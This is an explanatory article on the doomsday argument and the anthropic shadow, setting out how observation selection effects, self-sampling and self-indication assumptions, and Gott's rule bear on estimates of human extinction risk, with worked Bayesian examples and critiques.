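# The doomsday argument, the anthropic shadow and observation selection effects in estimates of extinction risk

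## Why being alive to ask complicates estimates of extinction

People who estimate the probability of human extinction usually take the dangers one at a time (nuclear war, engineered diseases, asteroid impacts, very large volcanic eruptions) and ask how likely each is to kill everyone. Since the early 1980s, some physicists and philosophers have also considered the fact that anyone making such an estimate is alive and belongs to a species that has not yet gone extinct. Two arguments hold that this fact should raise the estimate. The doomsday argument uses the place of people now living in the order of all human births to conclude that the total number of humans who will ever live is probably smaller, and extinction therefore probably nearer, than the other evidence alone would suggest. The anthropic shadow argument is that the worst natural disasters may be more frequent than the geological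 record suggests, because no one would be alive to find traces of a catastrophe that had killed everyone.

Most estimates of risk begin from a base rate, the frequency of an event in past cases of the same kind. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by dividing the number of fires by the number of houses. Humanity has never gone extinct, but any species able to check its own record would find the same, whether it had an even chance of dying out each century or was almost perfectly safe. Fossils provide an extinction rate for other animals, but none of those animals had farms, vaccines or hydrogen bombs, so how far that rate applies to humans is a guess.

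The risk from some individual hazards is easier to estimate. Teruji Thomas (2024) notes in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that geologists can use the dates and sizes of craters to estimate how often asteroids strike. But no one could find the crater of an impact that had permanently ended life on Earth.

### Selection effects

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002) opens with an example he credits to the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Someone nets a hundred fish from a pond, all longer than six inches. If the net catches all sizes equally well, this is good evidence that the pond holds few small fish. But if every fish under six inches slips through the mesh, the catch is no evidence about small fish, because it would look the same however many the pond held. This is a selection effect, in which the instrument samples only part of what the investigator wants to study.

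An observation selection effect is a limit on what evidence anyone can find, which arises because someone must exist to find it. Bostrom's example is the origin of intelligent life. People would observe that it arose on their own planet whether it arose on nearly every planet like Earth or on one in a trillion, because only planets with intelligent life have observers. Bostrom imagines a telepathic poll of every intelligent species in the cosmos. All of them would reply that life had evolved on their planet, so the answers would not be evidence of how easily life begins unless the pollster knew how many species had replied. The observation that intelligent life arose on Earth does count against one hypothesis, that such life is so improbable that it would most likely have arisen nowhere.

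Evidence that comes only from survivors can be biased without any observation selection effect. Francis Bacon wrote in 1620 of a man who was shown a temple picture of people who had made vows and escaped shipwreck. The man asked where the people who drowned after making vows were painted. Bostrom's *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* treats this as an ordinary selection effect, because somebody could have noticed that the drowned were missing from the picture. A catastrophe that killed all observers and prevented later ones would leave nobody to notice what was missing.

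### Bayes's theorem and the urn

Both arguments rest on a standard rule for changing one's mind. A credence is the degree of belief that a person gives to a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. The likelihood of a hypothesis is how probable that hypothesis makes the evidence. By Bayes's theorem, someone who learns a piece of evidence should multiply the credence in each hypothesis by its likelihood, and then rescale the results so that they add up to one again. With two hypotheses A and B, and evidence E, it is easier to work in odds, where the rescaling drops out:

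P(A given E) / P(B given E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E given A) / P(E given B)]

The odds after the evidence are the odds before it times the ratio of the likelihoods.

Suppose that an urn holds either ten tickets, numbered 1 to 10, or a million tickets, numbered 1 to 1,000,000. A fair coin toss decided which, so each possibility had an objective chance of one half, and the sensible starting odds are 1 to 1. You draw a ticket at random and it is number 7. The probability of drawing that ticket is one in ten if the urn holds ten tickets and one in a million if it holds a million. The likelihood ratio is therefore 100,000 to 1, and because the starting odds were even, the new odds in favour of the ten-ticket urn are also 100,000 to 1. *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* (Bostrom 1996), which uses balls instead of tickets, gives the credence as 0.99999.

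The starting odds still matter. If you had initially thought the large urn a thousand times more probable, drawing ticket 7 would leave you with odds of 100 to 1 for the small urn, or a credence of about 99%.

Bostrom answers that the odds shift because the drawn ticket has a different likelihood under each urn, not because any particular ticket is improbable if the urn is large. A draw can also favour the large urn, as ticket 500,000 would have done by ruling out the small one. Had you learned only that the ticket was number 10 or lower, without the exact number, the likelihoods would have been 1 for the small urn and one in 100,000 for the large one, and the odds would have moved by the same amount.

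### From tickets to people

No random draw assigned people to their places in history, so applying the arithmetic of the urn to them requires a further rule. Bostrom proposes the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which you should reason as if you were a random draw from the actual observers in your reference class. The reference class is the set of observers among whom you count yourself for this purpose. SSA is a rule about credences and does not require that a physical process placed people in history at random.

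His simplest case for the rule is a dungeon with a hundred cells and a prisoner in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red, and you are in one of them with no other clue to its colour. Most people agree that you should be 90% confident that your cell is blue. If all the prisoners bet on blue, ninety of them win. It makes no difference how the prisoners came to be in their cells, so long as they know nothing about it that bears on the colour.

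The dungeon has a hundred prisoners on any hypothesis, but in human history the number of people is itself in doubt. Under a rival rule, the self-indication assumption (SIA), your own existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to their number. In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, the physicist Ken Olum (2000) applies SIA by multiplying the credence in each hypothesis by the number of observers it contains, before using any other fact about yourself. Followers of SIA then treat themselves as a random draw among those observers, just as followers of SSA do, so the two groups disagree over whether to apply the extra weight first.

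The two rules give different answers in a small example. A fair coin toss determines which of two worlds will exist. One has 10 people, numbered 1 to 10, and the other has 100, numbered 1 to 100. You know this setup and that you are alive, but you have not yet seen your number.

With SSA alone, you have learned nothing so far about how the coin fell, since either world would have contained people. Your credence in the world of 10 is therefore one half. Then you see that you are number 7. This has a probability of 1/10 in the small world and 1/100 in the large one, so the odds in favour of the small world rise from 1:1 to 10:1, and your credence in it rises to 10/11.

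With SIA, you begin by weighting each world by its population. Before you see your number, the odds of the small world to the large one are 10 to 100, so your credence in the small world is 1/11. Seeing the number 7 then multiplies the odds by ten, as before, and brings them back to even.

| | Credence in the world of 10 before you see your number | Credence after you see that you are number 7 |
|---|---|---|
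| SSA alone | 1/2 | 10/11 (about 91%) |
| SSA with SIA | 1/11 (about 9%) | 1/2 |

Learning that you have a low number should raise your credence in the small world on any consistent view. A number above 10 would have made you certain of the large world, and if one possible result would raise your credence in the large world, the opposite result must lower it. It is therefore incoherent to answer one half both before and after learning your number, even though the coin was fair and a low number doesn't prove which world you are in. Bostrom shows this with a similar puzzle about a coin and one or two bearded men. SSA and SIA disagree about what your credence should be before you learn your number.

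Olum traces the disagreement to how we treat people who might have existed but do not. Suppose both worlds existed side by side. Of the 110 people, 10 would live in the small world, and two people would have the number 7, one in each world. Your credence in being in the small world should then be 1/11 before you look at your number and 1/2 after you see that it is 7. SIA gives the same figures, and Olum, Bostrom and the philosopher John Leslie all accept this kind of reasoning when all the people are actual. If only one of the worlds is real, Olum would still count the inhabitants of the other in the same way, but Bostrom and Leslie would not. Each side's reasons are discussed later, with the case against the two arguments.

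The choice of reference class can matter as well. If the ninety extra people in the large world were rocks, there would be ten observers on either hypothesis, because nobody could have turned out to be a rock. Learning that you are number 7 would then leave your credence in the small world at one half, even with SSA alone. If they were chimpanzees, SSA alone would give 10/11 if chimpanzees belong in your reference class and one half if they do not. Bostrom lists other doubtful members, among them Neanderthals, people who could not follow the reasoning, angels and superintelligent computers. The choice of reference class would have made no difference in the dungeon, because the number of observers there was the same on every hypothesis.

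### Two arguments and where they came from

The doomsday argument replaces the tickets with people. The evidence is a person's birth rank, n, which is their position in the order of all human births. Bostrom put it at around 60 billion for people alive at the start of this century. The unknown is N, the total number of humans who will ever live. Any conclusion is therefore about how many people are still to come, and converting that into a date requires an assumption about how many are born each year. The argument also does not identify a cause of extinction. Brandon Carter, the astrophysicist who first thought of it, does not think it requires a catastrophe. In *Anthropic measure of hominid (and other) terrestrials*, Carter (2011) prefers to call it the "finitude" argument, because a slow decline in population would satisfy it as well as a nuclear war.

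The anthropic shadow is the range of past natural catastrophes that people could not find in their record because those events would have prevented their existence. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, apply the idea to asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, nearby exploding stars and violent solar flares, and argue that estimates based on past frequencies are too low for the deadliest of these. Their evidence is craters, ash and traces in ice, and their calculation does not use birth rank. They add that deep history generally provides little information about human-made dangers.

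Someone can accept the doomsday argument and reject the anthropic shadow, or the reverse. A person might think that craters understate the danger from asteroids and still expect trillions of descendants, because later generations will learn to deflect them. Another might take a birth rank of 60 billion as a sign that the total number of humans who will ever live is small, while trusting geologists' impact rates as they stand. Bostrom, for example, wrote in 2002 that he thought the doomsday argument ultimately fails, and in 2010 he co-wrote the paper on the anthropic shadow.

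Carter did not publish the doomsday argument when he devised it. It is usually dated to a 1983 lecture, though in *Doomsday Revisited* (2022) Carter remembers presenting it at a Cambridge meeting forty years earlier. In his 1983 paper, *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, he instead warned biologists about how they read the evolutionary record. Leslie was the first to set out the doomsday argument in print, in the Bulletin of the Canadian Nuclear Society for May 1989, according to *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, a bibliography of work on the far future. He later wrote more than a dozen papers and a book, *The End of the World* (1996), about it. The astrophysicist Richard Gott found a version independently and published it in Nature in 1993, with a general rule for predicting how long something will last from how long it has already lasted.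 Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* followed in 2002, and its reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews knew of no other book-length treatment of observation selection effects. Ćirković and colleagues named the anthropic shadow in a 2010 paper in Risk Analysis, a journal read by professional risk analysts.

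## The case that our place in human history points to earlier extinction

Carter and Leslie present the doomsday argument as a correction to an existing estimate. You first estimate the probability that humanity will end early, using what you know about nuclear weapons, diseases and asteroids. You then take your birth rank into account, which raises the probability that the total number of humans who will ever live is small.

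In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Leslie imagines that humanity spreads through the galaxy. Someone alive today might then be among the first 0.00001% of all humans. If humanity dies out soon, that person's position is fairly ordinary, because the population has grown so fast that a good share of all the people who ever lived are alive now. Leslie thinks that, without evidence to the contrary, we should prefer to see our position as ordinary.

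The arithmetic is that of the urn. Suppose that N, the total number of humans who will ever live, is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and that your other evidence gives the smaller total a probability of 5%. There have been about 117 billion births so far, by the count in Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?* At today's rate of 132 million births a year, humanity would reach the smaller total in about 630 years and the larger one in about 1.5 million. Under SSA, the probability of having any particular birth rank is 1/N, so long as N is at least that large. The smaller total therefore has a likelihood 1,000 times that of the larger:

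odds after = (5 / 95) × 1,000 ≈ 53 to 1

That is a probability of about 98%. The birth rank cancels out of the ratio, so Bostrom's older figure of 60 billion would give the same answer.

As with the urn, the result depends on the initial estimate. Someone who first put the risk at 1% would raise it to 91%, and someone who first put it at one in a million would raise it to one in a thousand. Leslie accepts this and claims only that the probability should rise. Leslie also thinks that nuclear disarmament or better asteroid monitoring would lower it again, and hopes that people who accept the argument will work harder at both.

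Real uncertainty about N covers many possible totals, not just two. In *Reasoning about doom*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz spreads the initial credence evenly over every total from 1 to 10^100. Multiplying by 1/N makes a total of exactly 200 billion a thousand times as probable as one of exactly 200 trillion, but there are far more large totals than small ones, so every tenfold range above the present count ends up with the same credence. The chance that N is below 100 trillion is then only about 3%, though this is still an enormous increase from the initial chance of about one in 10^86.

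Schwarz also offers a version in which only two outcomes are possible. People have built a device that will either kill everyone or secure humanity's survival for millions of years, depending on whether some unmeasured digit of a physical constant is even or odd. The two possibilities seem equally likely. But if the total number of people who ever live would be 100 billion in the first case and 100 trillion in the second, an early birth rank makes the fatal digit 99.9% probable. A defender of the argument has to accept that the order of human births is evidence about a physical constant, which Schwarz finds unreasonable on its face.

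### Gott's rule

Richard Gott's version seems to need no initial estimate at all. It rests on what Gott calls the Copernican principle, the idea that the observer's position is not special. Suppose that you come across something at a moment that is equally likely to fall anywhere in its lifetime. There is a 95% chance that the moment falls in the middle 95%, and so in neither the first fortieth nor the last. At the start of that middle stretch, one fortieth of the lifetime has passed and thirty-nine fortieths remain, so the future is 39 times as long as the past. At the end of it, the future is 1/39 of the past. More generally, the future is at least Y times the past whenever the past makes up no more than 1/(1 + Y) of the whole, which gives

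P(future ≥ Y × past) = 1 / (1 + Y)

*Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old. *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, published in Nature in 1993, uses this age to predict with 95% confidence that humanity will last between 0.2 and 8 million years in total. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007) restates the forecast as between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

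The same reasoning can use births instead of years. Scientific American places us in the middle half of all births, which implies a total of 156 to 468 billion people, and converts the number of births still to come into years at the present birth rate.

| | Time left, 50% confidence | Time left, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Counting years (200,000 so far) | 67,000 to 600,000 years | 5,100 to 7.8 million years |
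| Counting births (117 billion so far, 132 million a year) | 295 to 2,659 years | about 23 to 34,600 years |

The 50% ranges do not overlap because the human population has grown. *The Doomsday Argument is Reasonable and Mostly Points to Longevity*, an essay that defends the argument, estimates that half of all births to date came after about AD 180, in the last 1% of the species' existence. A future as long as our past would last another 200,000 years, but at the present birth rate, it would take less than 900 years for as many people to be born as have been born so far.

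The philosopher Elliott Sober notes in *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument* that treating the present as a random moment in human history agrees with treating ourselves as random people only if births are spread evenly over time. Anyone who reasons from SSA should count births, as Bostrom does, because most people live in crowded periods. The resulting dates depend on the assumed birth rate. If births fell to a tenth of today's number and stayed there, the range of 295 to 2,659 years would become 2,950 to 26,590.

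Gott's derivation mentions no prior (the credences that someone holds before the update), but as a forecast from a known age or birth rank it corresponds to one. Let the initial credence in each total be proportional to 1/N. This gives every tenfold range the same weight, so a total between 1 and 10 trillion is as probable as one between 10 and 100 trillion. The likelihood supplies another factor of 1/N, and the credences after the update are proportional to 1/N². Adding up all the totals from some number Z upwards then gives

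P(N ≥ Z) = n / Z

which is Gott's rule with Z = (1 + Y)n. The initial weights add up to infinity, but the final ones add up to one. For a count in years, the total duration T takes the place of N.

Gott takes this prior from Harold Jeffreys, who used it for a traveller who sees a tram numbered 100 in an unfamiliar town. The traveller should conclude that there is an even chance the town has at least 200 trams and a one in ten chance it has at least 1,000. Applied to 117 billion births, the same prior gives a 41.5% chance that N is below 200 billion and a 0.06% chance that it is above 200 trillion. Gott's result is therefore a special case of the Carter–Leslie shift, the one where the starting estimate contains no information about how long species or civilisations tend to last.

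### Plays, presidents and dogs

Gott first used the rule in 1969, when he visited the eight-year-old Berlin Wall. The rule gave the Wall an even chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later. One success at even odds is slight evidence for the rule, and there is also a selection effect in how the story reached us. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, the physicist Carlton Caves (2000) quotes Gott recalling that after the Wall fell, he decided to write up the method. Had the Wall lasted longer than 24 years, few people might have heard of the forecast.

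The later tests are better, because Gott picked the cases before knowing the results. On 27 May 1993, the day the Nature paper appeared, 44 plays and musicals were running on and off Broadway. Gott found out how long each had been open and waited. By 2007, 40 had closed, all within the 95% limits, and the other four had passed their lower limits. *Marisol* had been open for 7 days and ran for 10 more, while *Cats* had been open for 3,885 days and ran for another 2,663. Gott also tested the forecast on the 313 heads of state and government in office on the same day. It was right in 295 of the 312 decided cases, or 94.55%.

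Limits of 1/39 and 39 times the past duration are easy to satisfy. Sober compares this kind of test to checking whether a coin is fair by seeing if a hundred tosses produce between 1 and 99 heads. One of the referees for his paper made a stricter check by looking at whether Gott's date fell evenly across the runs of the shows. For the 38 shows that had closed by the start of 2002, the date fell in the first half of the run 20 times and in the second half 18 times, with no heavy clustering anywhere. The shows therefore pass the stricter test too, at least if the six still open did not upset the pattern.

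Caves objects that Gott's rule gives badly wrong answers about things we know about. Suppose you knock on the wrong door and meet a stranger on her 50th birthday. The rule gives 95% confidence that she will live between 1.28 and 1,950 more years. It also gives her an even chance of passing 100 and a one in three chance of passing 150.

Caves tried to get Gott to bet on Gott's rule. In 1999 Caves's colleagues had 24 dogs at home, six of them over ten years old. Under the rule, each of the six had an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet $1,000 per dog that it would not, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour, and Gott declined. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves 2008) reports that all six dogs died early enough that Caves would have won every bet.

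Gott answers that the oldest dogs in a group are special by definition. The rule applies to a dog picked at random, or to all 24 together, and Gott expected the 95% limits to hold for at least 22 of them. He calculated from mortality tables that the limits would also hold for 96% of people alive in 1993, though less often for the very young and the very old.

Caves agrees, and thinks this exposes the flaw in the argument. In a large group of things observed at random points in their lives, about half will be in the first half, whatever their typical lifespan. But a dog known to be twelve does not necessarily have an even chance of reaching twenty-four, because its prospects depend on how long dogs live. The Broadway shows and the world leaders were groups observed at random points, so Caves would also have predicted Gott's successes. Those successes confirm that the rule is right on average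 over a mixed collection, which neither side disputes. They do not establish whether it is a good guide to a single thing whose age we know, such as humanity.

Gott replies that better information should replace the rule wherever it exists. When Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, the rule gave him between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. The record of earlier presidents and the constitutional limit on terms narrowed this to between 226 and 2,796, and he served 2,795 more. No such record exists for intelligent species, so Gott considers the rule the best available. Caves also allows the rule for things with no identifiable time scale, but the two disagree about whether humanity is one of them.

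Sober doubts it, because we know how long many other species have lasted. Mammal species last about 2 million years on average, and Gott calculated from this that humanity would have between 50,000 and 7.4 million more years. The upper limit is close to that of his original range, but the lower limit is ten times higher. However, the lifespans of other mammals reflect the dangers those mammals face. Neither calculation includes the human-made dangers that most worry people who estimate extinction risk today, and data on Broadway closings can't provide that information.

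### Whether anything was drawn at random

Caves also disputes the prior behind Gott's rule. Someone who comes across things at random moments will more often find long-lasting ones, because they are around for longer. This multiplies the credence in each duration T by T, which cancels the 1/T likelihood of the observed age. Learning the age then only rules out durations shorter than that age. Gott's rule would follow only if the initial credences, before either adjustment, were proportional to 1/T² rather than 1/T. Followers of SIA, whose case is discussed later, apply the same cancellation to births.

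Gott accepts the cancellation when typical lifetimes are known, but not when their scale is unknown. For example, you were probably born in a larger town than one picked at random from a map. But if you don't know how large towns are, you still don't know how large yours is, and a prior proportional to 1/N remains appropriate. Gott adds that any estimate based on observing our own species already accounts for it probably lasting longer than most because it is ours. This second answer is weaker, because an estimate based on asteroid impact rates and the chance of nuclear war doesn't include that adjustment unless somebody adds it.

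Sober objects to an earlier step in the argument, treating one's place in history as a random draw. This is a claim about the world, so observation can count against it. If Gott were right, species that have already lasted a long time should tend to outlast younger ones. But the biologist Leigh Van Valen found that, within a given group of organisms, the chance that a genus or family dies out does not depend on its age. Sober concedes that these are genera and families, not species, but concludes that no general law connects past and future duration. Individual animals, for example, are closer to death the older they are. Gott can reply that the rule was meant only for cases where such data are missing, but Sober recommends collecting data in those cases.

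Leslie's version faces the same complaint. Leslie answers that people use urns to model many things that involve no urn. Suppose that Jim and Mike drive equally often in the same city, and Jim has had twenty accidents while Mike has had none. If they were equally good drivers, this would be as unlikely as drawing Jim's ball twenty times in a row from an urn with one ball for each man, replacing the ball after each draw, so they probably aren't. Sober responds that driving exposes each man to some chance of an accident, whereas no random process assigns birth dates. A defender of SSA can grant this, since the reasoning about the prisoners in the dungeon didn't require a random process either.

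Sober also suggests a test of Leslie's assumption, but it relies on a prediction that the assumption does not imply. The test uses several organisations of equal age that all still exist and that one person joined at different times. Sober argues that, if Leslie is right, the organisations the person joined earliest should tend to close first, and sees no sign that they do. But if the joining date is a random point in an organisation's life, every date up to the present is equally probable, whether the organisation will close next year or in a century. Among organisations that have all survived until now, an early joining date is therefore no sign of a short life. The objection that no random process assigned our birth ranks still stands, but this test does not strengthen it.

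The count by births can also be applied to people in the past. According to *The Doomsday Argument is Reasonable and Mostly Points to Longevity*, a farmer in 2000 BC, after 25 billion births, would have expected an even chance of extinction by 219 BC, which has long passed. The date would have been 3210 for a farmer in AD 180 and 4220 for one in 1200. A defender can accept the early miss, because doubling the number of births so far gives too low a total for everyone in the first half of human history and too high a total for everyone in the second half. Again, this is true of all people taken together, and we can't infer from it which half we are in. For someone alive today, the essay gives an even chance of extinction by 2919 and an 8% chance by 2100.

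### Who belongs in the count

Counting births requires choosing a reference class, the group whose births count. Scientific American questions why the class should exclude Neanderthals or intelligent aliens, and whether our descendants gradually turning into cyborgs would count as doom. Wider classes generally end later than narrower ones. A commenter on the essay about longevity would include only people who think about this kind of argument, starting around 1970, and gets an even chance that the class will end by 2082. That class could end without anyone dying, if people lost interest in the subject. The objection is that a forecast of extinction should not depend on a boundary that no fact determines.

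Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, answer this objection with what they call full indexical conditioning. A reasoner, Alice, uses everything she knows about herself as evidence. The likelihood of this evidence is the probability that a person with exactly her memories exists, multiplied by the probability that Alice is the one selected from the class, given that she exists. Her memories include her birth rank, so only one position in history could be hers. The first probability is therefore a tiny constant for any N large enough to include that position, and zero otherwise. The second is 1/N. The product has the same factor of 1/N as the Carter–Leslie argument, for the same reason.

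They begin their treatment of the reference class with a simpler example, in which Alice was born in Wales and wonders about the populations of Wales and the United States. If her class is everyone in those two countries, her birth in Wales supports each hypothesis in proportion to the Welsh share of the combined population it implies. If she initially spreads her credence evenly over the possible shares, she would raise the probability that Wales has more people from 1/2 to 3/4. If the class is instead everyone in the United Kingdom and North America, the likelihood becomes the Welsh share of that larger population, which is the UK's share of the total multiplied by the Welsh share of the UK population. Alice's birth in Wales is therefore evidence about each of these shares, whichever class she starts with.

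The same step takes her from *Homo sapiens* to the genus *Homo*. Alice is one member of the genus out of N_H, and

1 / N_H = (share of *Homo* that is *Homo sapiens*) × (1 / N_S)

where N_S is the number of *Homo sapiens*. She can run a doomsday argument for the species and another for the genus, each with its own factor of 1/N. Brewer and colleagues conclude that the choice of class does not affect substantive conclusions, provided that the class is at least as large as the group in question. This condition disposes of the class of people who think about doomsday arguments, which is too small for a question about all humans.

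It does not determine which of two classes to use when both are large enough. In the earlier example, the total number of humans was either 200 billion or 200 trillion, with a 5% probability on the smaller total. If the class also includes other thinking beings, the likelihood becomes one divided by the size of the whole class. The effect on the 5% then depends on how the number of other beings is related to the number of humans.

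| Other thinking beings in the class | Likelihood ratio in favour of 200 billion humans | Probability of 200 billion humans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 98% |
| Nine for every human | 1,000 | 98% |
| 1,000 trillion, however many humans there are | 1.2 | 6% |

In the second row, the human share of the class is the same on both hypotheses, so widening the class changes nothing, as Brewer and colleagues found. In the third row, the number of non-human members is the same on both hypotheses. The whole class then has about 1,000 trillion members on one hypothesis and 1,200 trillion on the other, so Alice's evidence hardly distinguishes them. Brewer and colleagues say that the share must stay in the calculation when estimating the number of *Homo sapiens*, and that reasoners must assign it a prior. But if the share varies with the number of humans under that prior, the result again depends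 on the class.

Their answer works well for our extinct relatives. If Neanderthals and the other early species added a fixed 10 billion to the count, the ratio would fall only from 1,000 to about 950, and the probability would stay at 98%. For a class of all thinking beings, the result depends on facts that nobody knows. If the universe holds vast numbers of them and their fate is independent of ours, counting them gives almost no shift in the probability, while counting only humans still gives 98%. If civilisations tend to survive or die out for the same reasons, their numbers rise and fall with ours, and counting them all still gives most of the shift.

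## The case that a record of survival hides natural dangers

The anthropic shadow argument is based on past disasters rather than births. Geologists use the remains of past eruptions to estimate how often supervolcanoes erupt, but a planet that has had more of the deadliest eruptions is less likely to have anyone alive to study them. Ćirković and colleagues calculate how much error this could introduce into the estimates.

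Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe in some stretch of the past. It happens with probability P, and if it happens, humanity survives with probability Q. People can exist today in two ways. Either there was no catastrophe, which has probability 1 − P, or there was one and humanity came through it, which has probability PQ. By Bayes's theorem,

probability that it happened, given that we exist = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

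The paper's example is an eruption like that of Toba, on Sumatra, 74,000 years ago. Suppose that such an eruption has an even chance of happening in a million years and that humanity has a one-in-ten chance of surviving it. With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, the formula gives 0.05/0.55, or 1/11. To see why, imagine 200 planets like Earth. The eruption happens on 100 of them, and people survive on ten of those. People also survive on the 100 planets without an eruption. The eruption therefore happened on half of all the planets but on only 10 of the 110 that still have people.

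The authors divide the true probability by the one that survivors would find, and call the result overconfidence:

overconfidence = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

In the example the ratio is 0.55/0.1, or 5.5, so they conclude that the eruption is 5.5 times as probable as we would first estimate. As Q approaches zero, the numerator approaches 1 − P and the ratio grows without limit. If P stays at one half, the ratio is 50.5 when the chance of survival is one in a hundred, and about 500 when it is one in a thousand. They place no confidence in historical estimates for events that would certainly kill everyone, because when Q is zero, no survivor has the catastrophe in their past, however probable it was. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007) already contained the same calculation, with the remark that we can expect a great catastrophe tomorrow but cannot expect to find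 traces of one from yesterday.

The second model allows for several disasters. There are N occasions on which one could happen (this N is not the number of humans). On each occasion a disaster has probability α, and each disaster has probability β of being lethal. The probability that exactly k disasters happen and that observers survive them all is

C(N, k) × α^k × (1 − α)^(N − k) × (1 − β)^k

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k occasions out of N. Adding this up over every possible k gives (1 − αβ)^N, the probability that anyone is left to look at the record. With four occasions and both probabilities at one half, that is about 32%. Across a large set of planets with different values of α and β, the survivors would live mostly where disasters are rare or mild, and their histories would be a biased sample of the whole set.

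The model can also be used to estimate α and β from a record of past disasters, starting from the assumption that all values are equally likely. People who find no disasters in their past learn nothing about how lethal disasters are. People who find disasters on two of four occasions can infer that β is probably low, and their average estimate of it falls from 1/2 to 1/4. Their estimate of α, however, is the same as it would be if the disasters had been harmless, because α and β are in separate factors of the formula. For a known number of past disasters, the second model therefore does not produce the underestimate that the first one does. This result is close to Thomas's objection to the whole argument.

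### Which dangers the shadow could cover

Ćirković and colleagues set three conditions for a hazard to be affected by the anthropic shadow: it could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, its frequency is uncertain, and estimates of that frequency come largely from Earth's own record. Impacts, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and solar flares meet these conditions to different degrees.

Evidence from beyond Earth weakens the bias because it doesn't depend on Earth having been lucky. Astronomers count asteroids with telescopes and see stars explode in other galaxies, too far away to threaten Earth. We could not estimate the chance of a collision with a black hole from Earth's history alone, but we can from what we know about the stars around the Sun. The Moon preserves craters well because erosion there is very weak, but dating large numbers of them is too difficult, and most of the large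 ones date from a heavy bombardment about 4 billion years ago. Estimates of impact risk may still be biased, partly because there may be dark comets that telescopes miss and that we could detect only from their past traces.

Supervolcanoes have no comparable outside check. *Anthropic Shadow* calls the Toba eruption perhaps the one existential catastrophe that almost happened, and by some accounts it left only about 1,000 people alive. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, cite evidence against this. Communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, sediments from Lake Malawi show no sign of a volcanic winter, and most great apes had no population collapse at the time. A short, severe catastrophe is still possible. But if the chance of surviving an eruption like Toba was 90% instead of 10%, the ratio in the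 first model falls from 5.5 to 1.06.

Ćirković and colleagues plot the size of known impact craters against their age, using a 2010 database. The plot shows no large, recent craters, and the only clear outlier is Chicxulub, the 65-million-year-old crater linked to the extinction of the dinosaurs. They read the gap as a possible illustration of the anthropic shadow, so they do not infer from the absence of a 100-kilometre impact in the past million years that such impacts are improbable.

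The gap is weak evidence because large impacts are so rare that a short recent period would contain few of them anyway. If impacts of some size happen once in 100 million years on average, there is a 90% chance of finding none in the last 10 million, even if they are harmless. Detecting the shadow would require showing that large recent craters are scarcer than expected from the rate of impacts elsewhere in the solar system, and the plot doesn't include that comparison.

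### Cosmic rays and particle colliders

The effect should be strongest for disasters that nobody could survive, such as vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and if a small bubble of a lower state formed, it would expand at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Hut and Rees (1983), in *How stable is our vacuum?*, asked whether a particle accelerator could start such a bubble and concluded that the chance was negligible, because cosmic rays had already collided at far higher energies without doing so.

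Ćirković and colleagues reply that people would find a record of harmless collisions whatever the danger, because nobody would be here if one of those collisions had started a bubble. They describe Hut and Rees as relying on the survival of the Earth and the Moon for 4.5 billion years, but the 1983 paper counts about 100,000 collisions within our past light cone, the region from which light has had time to reach us. In *Vacuum Stability*, Hut gives their energies as up to 100,000 times those of the strongest cosmic-ray collisions in Earth's atmosphere. Counting over this larger region does not answer the objection, however, since a bubble that started there would generally have reached us by now.

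Ćirković and colleagues still accept Hut and Rees's point that any accelerator would cause far fewer dangerous collisions than nature does. If the natural risk is tiny, even multiplying it by ten makes little difference. But Ćirković and colleagues argue that our survival cannot establish that the natural risk is tiny.

They make the same complaint about the safety report for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the accelerator near Geneva. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) estimates that cosmic rays have already carried out the equivalent of 100,000 complete LHC programmes on Earth, "and the planet still exists". But the report also considers the Sun, other stars, and very dense objects such as white dwarfs. Besides vacuum decay, it covers microscopic black holes and strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into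 more of their own kind. If cosmic rays could destroy stars by producing black holes or strangelets, we could be alive to notice that stars were missing, so the objection is much weaker for these dangers than for vacuum decay.

Physicists can also calculate the danger from theory, without using survival as evidence. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, finds that starting a bubble would take about 1,000 overlapping Higgs bosons, the particles associated with the field that gives other particles mass. Even an extremely energetic collision is about as unlikely to produce this arrangement as the vacuum is to decay by itself. The calculation assumes that the Standard Model, the current theory of particles, holds at energies far beyond those reached in any experiment.

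### What Earth's late formation implies

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, looked for evidence that would look different to survivors in a safe universe than to survivors in a dangerous one. For most of the disasters they consider, their evidence is the survival of other planets and stars. A planet that had collapsed into a black hole would still pull on its neighbours, so we know that none from Mercury to Neptune has done so in 4.6 billion years. Many stars have lasted more than 10 billion years. This test does not work for vacuum decay, because its bubble would travel at the speed of light and nobody could see it destroy another planet before it arrived here.

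For vacuum decay they use the date at which Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Let τ be the average time before a region of space is destroyed, so that the probability that a region is still intact at time t is e^(−t/τ). If τ is short, nearly all observers should find themselves on planets that formed early, because few regions last long enough to produce late ones. Suppose observers take equally long to appear on a planet like Earth and on one that formed 5 billion years earlier. If τ is 1 billion years, the earlier planet is e^5, or about 150, times as likely to last long enough to produce them. If τ is 10 billion years, it is only 1.6 times as likely.

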